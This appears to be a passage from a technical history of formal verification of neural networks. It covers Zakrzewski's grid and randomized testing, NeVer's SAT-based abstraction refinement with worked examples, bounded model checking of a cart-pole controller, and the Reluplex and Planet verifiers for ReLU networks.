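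All the error bounds are relative to the simulator. If the simulator misrepresents the tank, a network trained on its data will be wrong too, and comparing the network with the simulator will not reveal the mistake. Zakrzewski suggested allowing for an inaccurate sensor model by widening the assumed noise. He also accepted that the authorities might have to certify the simulator and the physical sensors along with the network.

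The proof also applies only while the state of the tank stays inside the domain. Look-up table software usually moves an out-of-range input to a nearby value inside the range, and Zakrzewski proposed doing the same for a network that replaces a table. This keeps the output within its proved limits, but the gauge may still show the wrong quantity of fuel. The patent also assumes exact arithmetic. Zakrzewski did not expect rounding errors to be a major problem, but left them to be dealt with during certification.

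### The cost of a grid

The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A grid with 20 points along each of six inputs has 20⁶ points, or 64 million. Halving the margin means halving the spacing along every input, which takes about 64 times as many evaluations.

Zakrzewski (2004), in *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets*, estimated the running time on a computer that could evaluate the network and the reference function 20 million times a second. With 21 points along each axis, the results are:

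| Dimensions | Grid points | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.08 million | 0.2 seconds |
| 10 | 1.67 × 10¹³ | just under 10 days |
| 20 | 2.78 × 10²⁶ | over 400 billion years |

Testing every grid point was practical for fuel gauging, because its grids typically had between one and ten million points. But some networks also receive earlier values of each signal, and each earlier value adds a dimension to the grid. A faster computer helps very little with such networks, because even one a thousand times as fast would need more than 400 million years for the 20-dimensional grid.

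When a network replaces a lookup table, the grid used to bound its error must be at least as fine as the table's own, so checking the network takes at least as many evaluations as the table has entries. Because the check happens once, on the ground, this is reasonable for a table that is too large to store on an aircraft, but not for one that is too large to compute.

### Random tests with a stated confidence

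For problems with many dimensions, Zakrzewski proposed giving up the guarantee and using random tests. The analyst fixes the output or error limits beforehand, draws M random inputs and rejects the network if any of them breaks a limit. If none does, the analyst concludes that the probability of a violation is below some small number ε. This is the same calculation as for Questar's 7,200 test samples, but with a confidence that the analyst chooses. To keep the chance of accepting a worse network below δ, the analyst needs

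M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε) ≈ ln(1/δ)/ε

This formula does not include the number of inputs, so a network with 200 inputs needs no more tests than one with two, although each test may take longer.

With ε and δ both set to one in a billion, the number of tests M is about 2 × 10¹⁰, which takes less than six hours at a microsecond per test. A standard formula that works for any number of observed failures would require about 10¹⁹ tests, which would take more than 300,000 years. In *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks*, Zakrzewski (2004) attributed the smaller number to considering only the case in which every test succeeds.

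However, aviation authorities usually state reliability per flight hour. A network that runs ten times a second runs 36,000 times an hour, so one failure in a billion hours means a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per run. (The 2004 patent application gives a figure ten times too high.) At a microsecond each, the tests would then take about 24 years on one processor.

Zakrzewski pointed out that other parts of the system might filter out a single bad output. If failures mattered only when three occurred in a row, and they were independent, a failure probability of about 3 in 100,000 per run would be low enough. But conditions in a fuel tank change little in a tenth of a second, so one failure is likely to be followed by another. Zakrzewski acknowledged this and wrote that a proper conversion would have to model the dependence between failures.

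Random tests also don't show where the remaining violations might be. They only put an upper bound on the total probability of bad inputs, and that bound holds only if the tests match the conditions of real flights.

Zakrzewski expected regulators to resist because they had traditionally required deterministic verification of software. The 2004 application contains several replies. Engineers already used random simulations to test complex aerospace algorithms. The simulator was itself only an approximation of the aircraft, with errors that engineers often described by probabilities, so a further uncertainty of one in a billion would change little. Regulators could also treat the network as a kind of sensor and its occasional errors as noise. The sensor comparison is the weakest reply, because a network repeats the same error whenever it receives the same input, while random noise varies between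 readings.

### The search for FAA approval

For a time, the Lipschitz method seemed headed for official use. Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski (2002), in *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications*, extended it to networks whose neurons compute polynomials instead of the logistic function. The logistic function's slope has a maximum over all inputs, but the slope of a polynomial such as x² grows without limit, so a Lipschitz constant for a polynomial network is valid only within a bounded domain. Like Zakrzewski's original networks, these were meant to replace look-up tables, this time in flight control.

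Hull and colleagues wrote that their methods formed the basis of a software tool that was "in the process of being qualified by the FAA" for verifying such networks. Qualification would have allowed developers to use the tool's results as evidence when seeking approval for flight software. It is unclear whether the FAA completed the process.

Later accounts suggest that the tool did not lead to the use of neural networks in airliners. Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues wrote in *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (2016), a study for the FAA, that adaptive systems had not been used in civil aviation. They defined these systems to include networks that engineers train during design and then freeze. AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), a study by aerospace companies, the FAA and NASA, described the industry as only "beginning to investigate" how to apply AI, and found little research on how to assure its safety.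 Zakrzewski, by then at Collins Aerospace, contributed to the study. According to the study, the first machine-learning systems in commercial aircraft would probably be ones that stopped learning before they entered service. In 2024 NASA was still offering "preliminary suggestions" for certifying networks of this kind.

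## Proving output limits with a SAT-based solver

Pulina and Tacchella, at the University of Genoa, built NeVer ("Neural networks Verifier"), the first verifier to check neural networks with a SAT-based solver, and presented it in 2010. Zakrzewski had laid a grid over the inputs, which becomes impractical when there are many inputs. NeVer instead divides each hidden neuron's logistic curve into pieces, and the solver looks for an input that would bring the neurons to a dangerous combination of pieces.

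NeVer checks a simplified model of the network, called an abstraction. The abstraction's possible outputs include all those of the real network, so if the abstraction cannot leave the safety limits, the network cannot either. However, the abstraction may leave the limits at an input where the network stays inside them. When NeVer finds such an input, called a spurious counterexample, it refines the abstraction, making it more precise, and tries again.

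### HySAT

The solver was HySAT, which uses the algorithm from *Efficient Solving of Large Non-linear Arithmetic Constraint Systems with Complex Boolean Structure*. The University of Oldenburg's *HySAT*, the solver's home page, describes a program that takes arithmetic constraints joined by "and", "or" and "not" and determines whether they can all hold together. Engineers could also use it to check systems in which a digital controller acts on a continuous process. (An earlier solver from the same developers had the same name.)

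HySAT handles logic and arithmetic in a single search, whereas an ordinary SMT solver leaves the arithmetic to a separate procedure. It keeps an interval for every variable, and a decision cuts one of them, for example by assuming x is below 0. Propagation then narrows the other intervals. If y = x + 1 and y must be at least 1, then x must be at least 0. An interval with no values left is a conflict, and the solver learns a clause from it much as GRASP did. The techniques that had made SAT solvers fast therefore also worked on arithmetic.

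HySAT accepts exponentials, so NeVer could have passed it the logistic function directly. Pulina and Tacchella gave HySAT only linear constraints because functions like the logistic make the problem undecidable, and even approximate reasoning about them might take too much computation for realistic networks. They reported no experiment comparing the two approaches.

### Boxes around the logistic curve

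The logistic curve always rises, and its slope never exceeds 1/4. Over a stretch of width p it can therefore rise by at most p/4:

0 ≤ σ(y + p) − σ(y) ≤ p/4

Pulina and Tacchella used this fact to cover the curve with boxes. They divided the possible values of a neuron's weighted sum, y, into cells of width p. If y lies in the cell from kp to (k+1)p, where k is a whole number, then

σ(kp) ≤ σ(y) ≤ σ(kp) + p/4

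The abstraction keeps only these two bounds, and the neuron's response may take any value between them. With p = 1, a weighted sum between 1 and 2 allows any response from 0.731 to 0.981. Reducing p to 0.5 halves the width and height of each box, so a weighted sum between 1 and 1.5 allows any response from 0.731 to 0.856.

At each end of the curve, where it is nearly flat, one long box replaces the separate cells. With p = 0.5, a box from 0 to 0.125 covers every sum below about −1.95, and a box from 0.875 to 1 covers every sum above about 1.95.

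The published formula mistakenly uses σ(⌊y/p⌋) in its bounds, where ⌊y/p⌋ is y/p rounded down to a whole number. The derivation requires σ(p·⌊y/p⌋). Without the factor p, the formula is correct in general only for p = 1. With p = 0.5 and y = −1, it gives an upper bound of 0.244, but the actual response, σ(−1), is 0.269, so a verifier that used the formula could classify an unsafe network as safe.

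This is probably a misprint, since Pulina and Tacchella derived the correct bound on the curve's rise just before giving the formula. NeVer's "unsafe" verdicts do not depend on the formula, because anyone can check them by running the network on the offending input. Its "safe" verdicts hold only if the program used the correct formula.

### From the network to a formula

For the small network, ν(x) = σ(x+1) − σ(x−1), the output must stay between 0 and 0.65 for x from −2 to 2. Let s_1 and s_2 be the responses of the two hidden neurons and v the output. The solver receives these constraints:

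−2 ≤ x ≤ 2

y_1 = x + 1 and y_2 = x − 1

v = s_1 − s_2

v < 0 or v > 0.65

It also receives the bounds for every cell of each neuron. With p = 1, one of these is "if y_1 is at least 1 and below 2, then s_1 is at most 0.981". As a clause, this becomes

(y_1 < 1) or (y_1 ≥ 2) or (s_1 ≤ 0.981)

The line about v is the negation of the requirement, so the network is safe if the solver finds the whole formula unsatisfiable.

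NeVer uses this formula in a loop:

1. Train the network and choose a starting value of p.
2. Build the abstraction and pass it to HySAT with the negated requirement.
3. If the formula is unsatisfiable, report that the network is safe and stop.
4. Otherwise, HySAT returns a box of inputs. Run the real network at the midpoint of this box. If the output breaks a limit, report that the network is unsafe and stop.
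5. If the output is within the limits, the counterexample is spurious. Divide p by a fixed number, the refinement rate, and return to step 2.

Pulina and Tacchella stated the abstract requirement for every box of inputs, including the one that contains the whole domain. For a box that large, the abstraction is no better than a single forward pass with intervals, however small p is. Refinement helps only if the solver considers one cell of each neuron at a time, as in the following example.

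### The proof on the small network

With p = 1, the abstraction gives these ranges:

| x | σ(x+1) | σ(x−1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to −1 | 0.269 to 0.519 | 0.047 to 0.297 | −0.028 to 0.472 |
| −1 to 0 | 0.500 to 0.750 | 0.119 to 0.369 | 0.131 to 0.631 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.731 to 0.981 | 0.269 to 0.519 | 0.212 to 0.712 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.881 to 1 | 0.500 to 0.750 | 0.131 to 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.953 to 1 | 0.731 to 0.981 | −0.028 to 0.269 |

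(Each cell includes its left end but not its right end, so x = 2 needs its own row. The table uses equal cells throughout, without the long boxes at the ends, and caps every response at 1.)

The abstraction can exceed the upper limit when x is between 0 and 1, and it can fall below the lower limit in two other places. Suppose HySAT returns the box from 0 to 1. At its midpoint, x = 0.5, the real network outputs 0.440, which is within the limits. The counterexample is therefore spurious, and p has to shrink.

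With p = 0.5, every cell is within the limits:

| x | Output |
|---|---|
| −2 to −1.5 | 0.097 to 0.347 |
| −1.5 to −1 | 0.177 to 0.427 |
| −1 to −0.5 | 0.256 to 0.506 |
| −0.5 to 0 | 0.315 to 0.565 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.337 to 0.587 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.315 to 0.565 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 0.256 to 0.500 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 0.177 to 0.378 |
| 2 | 0.097 to 0.269 |

The formula is now unsatisfiable, so the requirement holds. Using the long boxes at the ends of the curve would widen the overall range to between 0.019 and 0.625, which is still narrow enough for the proof.

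The solver does not have to try the cells one after another. Suppose it assumes that the output exceeds 0.65. Since σ(x−1) is at least 0.047, σ(x+1) must exceed 0.697. With p = 0.5, only boxes that start at 0.5 or above reach that high, so x + 1 is at least 0.5 and x is at least −0.5. This raises the lowest possible value of σ(x−1), and the same reasoning applies again:

| x is at least | σ(x−1) is at least | σ(x+1) must exceed |
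|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.047 | 0.697 |
| −0.5 | 0.182 | 0.832 |
| 0 | 0.269 | 0.919 |
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 1.028 |

A logistic response cannot exceed 1, so propagation alone produces a contradiction. The proof for the lower limit is even shorter. If the output is assumed to be negative, propagation raises the lower bound on x to −0.5 and then to 1. In that range, σ(x+1) is at least 0.881 and σ(x−1) is at most 0.856, which contradicts the assumption.

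This narrowing closely resembles Thrun's validity interval analysis, but when the narrowing stops, HySAT can continue by splitting an interval and examining each part. This lets it prove an upper limit of 0.5 for the version of the small network with duplicated neurons, where Thrun's method could not. Once the solver has chosen a cell for x + 1, both copies of σ(x+1) have to stay within the same box. With p = 0.125, the abstraction's highest output is 0.493, which proves the limit.

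NeVer's boxes are taller than they need to be. The logistic curve always rises, so it is highest at the right end of each cell, and a box could stop at that height instead of p/4 above its lowest point. With this change, the abstraction with p = 1 would put every output of the small network between about 0.07 and 0.61, and the first attempt would succeed.

### Weak points of the loop

The midpoint check can miss a real violation. Suppose the upper limit for the small network were 0.46, which its output exceeds for every x between about −0.15 and 0.15. With p = 1, HySAT could again return the box from 0 to 1, and the output at the midpoint would again be 0.440. NeVer would classify the counterexample as spurious even though the box contains x = 0.1, where the output is 0.461.

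NeVer would then refine the abstraction, which would take extra time but not produce a wrong verdict. But the solver might next return a box just outside the region of real violations, where the network's output is slightly below the limit. This could happen after every refinement, so the loop is sound but not strictly complete. Running the network at several points in each box, or starting a gradient search from the midpoint, would make a missed violation less likely.

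If the network stays inside its limits with some room to spare, a small enough p will always prove it. At any given input, the abstraction's output can differ from the real output by at most

(p/4) · (|c_1| + |c_2| + … + |c_m|)

where the c's are the output weights. Once this is smaller than the distance between the network's most extreme output and the nearest limit, no spurious counterexamples remain. In practice, the solver may run out of time before p is that small.

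NeVer also refines indiscriminately. Pulina and Tacchella adapted counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues had developed for checking hardware and software. That method uses the spurious counterexample to find where the model needs more detail. In NeVer, the spurious counterexample only triggers the next refinement, which shrinks p for every neuron along the whole curve, and Pulina and Tacchella called their version "counterexample-triggered". On the small network, a guided method could have split only the cells that produced the output of 0.712, then dealt with the two breaches of the lower limit when the solver found them.

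*pyNeVer*, a later tool from the same group, refines neurons individually. Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella tested it on nine networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, all of which satisfied the chosen requirement. The coarsest abstraction proved none of them safe, and full precision proved all nine safe in about 1,400 seconds in total. Refining at most one neuron in each layer proved seven safe and took about 150 seconds for the whole set. pyNeVer tracks sets of values with flat faces and solves linear programs, without a SAT solver.

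### Limits for the robot arm

Pulina and Tacchella tested NeVer on their PUMA 500 robot-arm network, which had six inputs and three hidden neurons. They wanted to prove that every prediction stayed within ±0.35 metres, as all the training examples did.

They started with p = 0.5 and a refinement rate of 1.1, and widened the limits until NeVer found a proof. They then tried to tighten them again:

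| Limits (metres) | Verdict | Loops | Solver time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.350 | Unsafe | 8 | 1.01 s | 1.95 s |
| ±0.450 | Unsafe | 9 | 2.10 s | 3.15 s |
| ±0.550 | Unsafe | 12 | 5.66 s | 6.87 s |
| ±0.575 | Safe | 11 | 4.99 s | 6.16 s |
| ±0.600 | Safe | 1 | 0.12 s | 0.79 s |
| ±0.650 | Safe | 1 | 0.13 s | 0.80 s |

The network's most extreme prediction therefore lies between 0.55 and 0.575 metres from zero. The proved limits are 64 per cent wider than the desired ones, and Pulina and Tacchella wrote that limits this wide would not be very satisfactory in practice.

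The limits closest to the true maximum were the hardest to prove. The first abstraction was precise enough to prove ±0.6, but proving ±0.575 took ten refinements, by which time p had fallen to about 0.19. Tightening the limit by those 2.5 centimetres made the solver take about 40 times as long.

### Precision and the size of the formula

Starting with a small p would avoid the refinements, but each solver call would take much longer. Pulina and Tacchella measured this with the limits of ±0.65, which NeVer could already prove with p = 0.5:

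| p | Variables | Clauses | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 599 | 2,501 | 0.13 seconds |
| 0.05 | 5,273 | 29,322 | 30 seconds |
| 0.005 | 50,774 | 443,400 | 27 hours |

The number of variables grows roughly in proportion to the number of cells, but the solver's time grows far faster. The first tenfold reduction in p multiplied the time by more than 200, and the second multiplied it by more than 3,000. The run with p = 0.05 took longer than all the solver runs for the previous table together. This is why NeVer starts with a coarse abstraction and refines it only when necessary.

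Even a solver a hundred times faster would not make up for the slowdown between p = 0.05 and p = 0.005. The University of Freiburg lists iSAT as HySAT's successor and iSAT3 as the successor to iSAT. *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"*, a commentary on the blog decomposition.al, cites speed-ups of between ten and a hundred times for iSAT3 over iSAT.

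The amount of computation also depends on the number of hidden neurons, whereas for Zakrzewski's method it depends on the number of inputs. A grid with 20 points along each of the arm's six joint angles has 64 million points. If the weighted sum of each hidden neuron spanned 20 cells, the three neurons would have at most 8,000 combinations of cells, many of which no input could reach. For a network this small, dividing up the neurons is clearly the better choice. With 30 hidden neurons, like the network in Zakrzewski's comparison with a look-up table, there would be about 10³⁹ combinations. A solver can rule out huge numbers of them with a single learned clause, but it isn't guaranteed to.

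### Retraining on spurious counterexamples

Pulina and Tacchella also used NeVer to improve the network by adding spurious counterexamples to the training data, which they called repair. They reasoned that a spurious counterexample is an input at which a slightly less precise network would break the limit, so training on it might make the next network safer.

In their first experiment, they took the spurious counterexample from the first loop of the check for ±0.575. For this set of joint angles, the network predicted 0.484 metres and the simulator gave 0.17. The prediction was within the limits under test but far outside the desired ones. They added the joint angles and the simulator's output to the training data and trained a new network.

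For comparison, they trained ten more networks, each with one randomly chosen input and its correct answer added to the original data. They then repeated the experiment, starting from the data that already contained the first counterexample. NeVer proved these limits:

| Round | With the counterexample added | With a random example added (ten networks) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.40 | ±0.47 to ±0.60 |
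| 2 | ±0.355 | ±0.40 to ±0.56 |

After two extra examples, the network was within half a centimetre of the desired limits. The random controls make this result more convincing, because if the choice of example made no difference, the repaired network would have a 1 in 11 chance of coming first out of 11, and a 1 in 121 chance of doing so twice in a row. Still, the experiment covers only two retrained networks for one robot arm, and Pulina and Tacchella had no theory to explain the improvement.

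The controls also show that retraining is unpredictable. In the second round, none of the ten random examples improved on the ±0.40 that NeVer had already proved, and after retraining with one of them, the tightest limits NeVer proved were ±0.56. Pulina and Tacchella warned that adding an example could leave NeVer unable to confirm limits it had proved before. A proof covers only the weights the solver examined, so every retrained network needs a new proof.

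The first experiment, like query learning, relied on a simulator to supply the correct answers. Pulina and Tacchella pointed out that people use networks mainly when they do not know the correct function. Their automatic version therefore labels each counterexample with the network's own output, adds it to the training data, retrains the network and reduces p, all within the loop.

It seems odd that this works, because for the joint angles above, the automatic method would add 0.484 as the correct answer and train the next network to repeat an error of 0.314 metres. Pulina and Tacchella argued that the network should approximate the true function well, but this is most doubtful for inputs such as counterexamples.

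Even so, after three loops and 3.11 seconds, the automatic method produced a network that NeVer proved safe within ±0.45, down from ±0.575. NeVer reported violations at the tighter limits of ±0.425, ±0.40 and ±0.35. These results do not rule out a repaired network that meets those limits, because each run retrains the network along a different path and stops at the first real violation.

Pulina and Tacchella did not report random controls for the automatic method. In the first experiment, one of the ten networks with a single random example had reached ±0.47, so the choice of counterexamples might explain little of an improvement to ±0.45.

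Pulina and Tacchella also tried automatic repair with p fixed at 0.5, since refining the abstraction slows the solver. NeVer again reached ±0.45, but only after 36 loops and 59 seconds, with most of that time spent on retraining. By then the added examples amounted to about a quarter of the original training set. They saw a high risk of overfitting because the network itself had labelled so many examples.

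### Objections to the case study

The commentary on decomposition.al called the approach promising but the requirement rather boring. An engineer can keep the output within a range by adding a line of code that moves any value outside it to the nearest limit. That would guarantee the range with less work than a proof, but it would hide errors like the prediction of 0.484 metres. In this study, the designers learned more from the counterexamples than from the final guarantee.

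According to the same commentary, the robot arm did not need a network, because the position of its tip can be calculated from the joint angles with ordinary geometry. The simulator calculated it this way. This made the method easy to test, since Pulina and Tacchella could check any counterexample against the correct position, but it left open whether the method would work for a function that only a network could provide.

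The more serious objection concerned network size. Training the original network took 0.64 seconds, so NeVer could retrain it in every loop. The commentary expressed doubt that repair would be practical for networks that take days or weeks to train, but described verification alone as still valuable. It also raised the question of how the method would apply to classification. Keeping the output between two limits is a sensible requirement for a position or a steering angle, but it does not define a safe answer to whether a picture shows a pedestrian.

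### Whether NeVer was the first

Pulina and Tacchella claimed to be the first to formally verify a "functional Machine Learning technique", meaning one that learns a function from examples. The closest work they found was a series of papers by Gordon on agents that adapt as they operate. Those papers dealt with systems that move between separate states, so their methods did not suit a network with continuous inputs and no memory.

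Their reference list includes neither Thrun nor Zakrzewski, whose methods had already produced guarantees for every input in a continuous domain. Pulina and Tacchella effectively corrected the claim in a 2018 paper with Leofante and others, which cited Zakrzewski's paper among the first attempts.

Model checking had also reached neural networks by then. A model checker explores the states that a system can pass through and determines whether they satisfy a stated property. Rodrigues, Costa and Siegelmann (2001), in *Verifying Properties of Neural Networks*, applied the technique to recurrent networks, whose neurons feed their outputs back into the network and so pass through an endless sequence of states. One of their examples has two neurons and an input u that is 0 or 1 at each step:

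new x_1 = f(−x_1 + x_2 + u)

new x_2 = f(x_1)

Here f(r) is 1 if r is positive and 0 otherwise. They proved that if both neurons start with the same value, some sequence of inputs makes the network return to the state (1, 0) infinitely often. This happens because a suitable first input leads to either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the network then alternates between these two states whatever the input.

In general, no program can settle every question of this kind about a recurrent network. But if all the weights are whole numbers, the network has only finitely many states, and Rodrigues and colleagues had written a program that did the proofs automatically. They were interested in the theory of computation and did not apply the program to a safety requirement. In the mid-2000s, other computer scientists used the model checker Uppaal to prove that a tiny network would learn the exclusive-or function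 before a deadline and keep giving correct answers afterwards.

These results count against the broader claims that the Genoa group continued to make. The *pyNeVer* paper states that automated verification of neural networks "was first proposed" in the 2010 paper, but Rodrigues and colleagues had an automatic verifier nine years earlier, though for a very different kind of network. In *NeVer 2.0*, Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella (2020) made the narrower and more defensible claim that NeVer was the first package to combine learning, automated verification and repair of shallow networks.

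Neither Thrun nor Zakrzewski used a SAT solver, and Rodrigues and colleagues' program built proof trees using its own rules. *Thoughts on "Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks"* (2016), a post on decomposition.al, called the 2010 paper the earliest serious attempt its author had found to verify a neural network with an SMT solver. No earlier example has been found since.

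## Making solver-based proofs work on larger networks

NeVer's formula grew with every gain in precision and every extra neuron, so solver-based proofs were limited to very small networks until 2017, when two new tools took advantage of a simpler kind of neuron.

### Faster solvers and a cart with a pole

SMT solvers were improving every year, so using a better one was the obvious way to handle larger networks. Pulina and Tacchella (2011) compared several solvers on proofs about networks in *Checking Safety of Neural Networks with SMT Solvers*, and followed this with an extensive evaluation in 2012. The networks remained small, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that this work was limited to a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Leofante and colleagues treat the problems that the 2012 evaluation exposed as the starting point for later research on deep networks.

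In *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2015), Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues tried to verify a network together with the physical system it controlled, a cart that moves along a rail while balancing a pole. Every 20 milliseconds, the network receives the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn, and its output sets the force on the cart. Each output affects the next input, so limiting each output separately would not show that the pole stays up. They therefore used bounded model checking, which writes a fixed number of steps into one formula to determine which states the system can reach.

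Their solver, iSAT3, accepts exponentials and cosines, so they could give it the logistic function directly instead of dividing it into cells. But it doesn't support loops or differential equations, and encoding one step of the cart's motion took over 400 constraints. Within a 15-minute limit, iSAT3 could compute which states the system could reach from a given starting range for three steps, or 0.06 seconds of motion. It could check whether the system would reach a particular set of states for only two steps.

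Much of the delay came from the order in which the solver updated its intervals. Suppose h₂ = x² and h₁ = x + h₂. If the interval for x changes and the solver updates h₁ first, it has to update h₁ again after h₂. The formula contained hundreds of constraints like these. Scheibler and colleagues replaced them with special routines that calculated the network's output and the cart's next state directly:

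| Question | Steps | Ordinary constraints | Special routines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which states can it reach? | 3 | 660 s | 0.4 s |
| Which states can it reach? | 500 | out of memory | 75 s |
| Can it reach this set? | 2 | 78 s | 0.5 s |
| Can it reach this set? | 10 | over 900 s | 1.7 s |

Five hundred steps cover ten seconds of motion. The longest run needed numbers with 1,024 binary digits, because safe rounding widens the intervals a little at every operation. Even with these gains, Scheibler and colleagues wrote that they had not solved safety verification, since they could handle only very basic requirements over short periods. The network was also small, with 26 nodes according to *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017).

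### Two states for each neuron

By then, many deep networks used the ReLU, max(0, r), where r is the neuron's weighted sum. A ReLU neuron is either active, passing on a positive sum unchanged, or inactive, outputting 0 when the sum is negative. Its response is linear in each state, so once a solver fixes the state, it needs no approximation. Twenty ReLU neurons have 2²⁰ combinations of states, about a million, compared with about 10²⁶ combinations of cells for twenty logistic neurons with 20 cells each.

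With ReLUs in place of its logistic functions, the small network becomes

ν(x) = max(0, x+1) − max(0, x−1), for x in [−2, 2]

Suppose its output must stay between 0 and 2.1. There are four combinations to check:

| First neuron | Second neuron | x | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | −2 to −1 | 0 |
| active | inactive | −1 to 1 | x + 1, so 0 to 2 |
| active | active | 1 to 2 | 2 |
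| inactive | active | none | – |

No input fits the last row, because x would have to be both at most −1 and at least 1. In the other rows, linear programming finds the exact limits of the output. The true range is 0 to 2, so the requirement holds. The same calculation would also prove an upper limit of exactly 2. NeVer could not prove a limit equal to a network's true maximum, because its boxes always leave some room above the curve.

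A SAT solver can record the impossible combination as the clause (first neuron active or second neuron inactive). In a larger network containing these two neurons, that clause would rule out a quarter of all combinations of active and inactive neurons.

General-purpose SMT solvers can accept this kind of problem as input, since each ReLU is a choice between two linear cases, but they did poorly on networks of realistic size. Katz and colleagues tested four of them on eight simple problems about networks with 300 ReLUs, whose states can combine in about 2 × 10⁹⁰ ways. With four hours for each problem, two solvers solved none and the other two solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, solved three.

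### Reluplex

Katz and colleagues' own solver, Reluplex, answered all eight questions, each in at most 93 seconds. It delays choosing a neuron's state for as long as possible.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, which gives every variable a trial value and repeatedly corrects the values that break a limit. Each neuron gets one variable for its weighted sum, y, and another for its response, s. Reluplex allows the two to disagree temporarily. Suppose the question is whether the small ReLU network can output 1.5 or more, and the search starts at x = 0:

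| Step | x | y₁ | s₁ | y₂ | s₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Raise the output | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | −1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Repair the first neuron | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

Raising the output to 1.5 forces s₁ up to 1.5, so s₁ no longer matches y₁. Reluplex repairs this by raising y₁, which also requires changing x. All the values are then consistent, so x = 0.5 is a solution, and Reluplex found it without splitting the problem into cases.

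After repairing the same neuron five times, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive. A small SAT-style search manages the cases. Each split narrows the possible values of other variables, which may determine whether other neurons are active. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the neurons often settled the rest. If Reluplex reaches a contradiction, it can trace the cause and undo several splits at once, as GRASP did.

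### Proofs about aircraft collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues developed Reluplex for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's designers had stored its advice in a look-up table of over two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. The table could be replaced with 45 networks that took up less than three megabytes. Zakrzewski had proposed the same kind of replacement for look-up tables in fuel gauges.

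Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left or right, and the system chooses the advice with the lowest score. Engineers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests cannot rule out a bad output for an untested input.

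Two of the requirements prohibited a network from advising "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was directly ahead. Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks tested, averaging about 11 minutes per network for one and 5 for the other. A third requirement capped the "clear of conflict" score when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in a total of 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four.

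Reluplex also found violations. In 35 networks, "clear of conflict" could receive the worst score even though the other aircraft was far away. This later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks were strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice. Another violation was a real disagreement with the look-up table. Simulations had also revealed it, and Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would address it.

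Whether following a network's advice prevents a collision also depends on how both aircraft move, so proving that the network gives the intended advice is not enough to prove that following it is safe. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with existing work on that question. They used floating-point numbers for speed, which introduced rounding errors. Reluplex measured the accumulated error every 5,000 simplex steps and corrected its equations when the error grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

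*Conv-Reluplex* was still building on the method in 2026: *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) presents a verification framework for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

### Planet

Ehlers published Planet in the same year, a verifier that gives a larger role to a SAT solver, MiniSat. MiniSat assigns states to the neurons one at a time, and linear programming checks whether any input could produce the states assigned so far.

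For this check to work early in the search, the linear program has to describe neurons whose states are still open. If a neuron's weighted sum y can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, Planet restricts its response s by three inequalities:

s ≥ 0, s ≥ y and s ≤ u·(y − l)/(u − l)

These inequalities enclose the bent ReLU graph in a triangle. In the small ReLU network, the first neuron's sum ranges from −1 to 3, so its response is at most 0.75x + 1.5. Combining this bound with the inequalities for the second neuron limits the output to between −0.25 and 2.25. Plain intervals give a wider range, from −1 to 3.

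The triangles alone do not prove the upper limit of 2.1, so Planet adds the assumption that the output exceeds 2.1 and recalculates the ranges. This restricts x to between 0.8 and 1.6, so the first neuron is active and its response is exactly x + 1. The second neuron's response is at least x − 1, so the output is at most 2. This contradicts the assumption, so MiniSat does not have to choose any neuron states.

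In a larger network, MiniSat has to choose states, and many of its choices lead to contradictions. When they do, Planet slightly relaxes the inequalities for each chosen state and minimises the total relaxation. This identifies a small set of choices that are already impossible together. The learned clause lists only those choices, so it rules out many more combinations than a clause listing every choice would.

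Ehlers tested Planet on a network that recognised handwritten digits with 95 per cent accuracy. It had 18 ReLU neurons and 48 pooling neurons, each of which outputs the largest of its 16 inputs. Together, these neurons have 2²¹⁰ possible combinations of states. (Ehlers gives 2¹⁶², apparently an arithmetic slip.) In one test, Ehlers used Planet to check whether small changes to a picture of a 3 could make the network read it as a 4. Planet proved in under two minutes that this was impossible if each pixel outside the border could change by up to 8 per cent. With changes of up to 12 per cent, it had no answer after four hours.

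Another test asked for an image that the network would score as a 2 by a wide margin over every other digit:

| Required margin | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | image found | 4 min 25 s |
| 30 | image found | 32 min 35 s |
| 35 | no answer | over 4 hours |
| 50 | proved impossible | 4 min 41 s |

As with NeVer's limits for the robot arm, the questions closest to the true maximum were the hardest.

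Ehlers also gave Planet's linear inequalities to Gurobi. On 500 questions about a network that predicted vehicle collisions, Gurobi was much too slow without the inequalities but slightly faster than Planet on most questions with them. Good linear bounds evidently mattered at least as much as the SAT search. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) likewise notes that Planet's bounds were tighter than Reluplex's, but criticises Planet for having no heuristic for choosing which neuron to split next.

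### Why no verifier can be fast on every network

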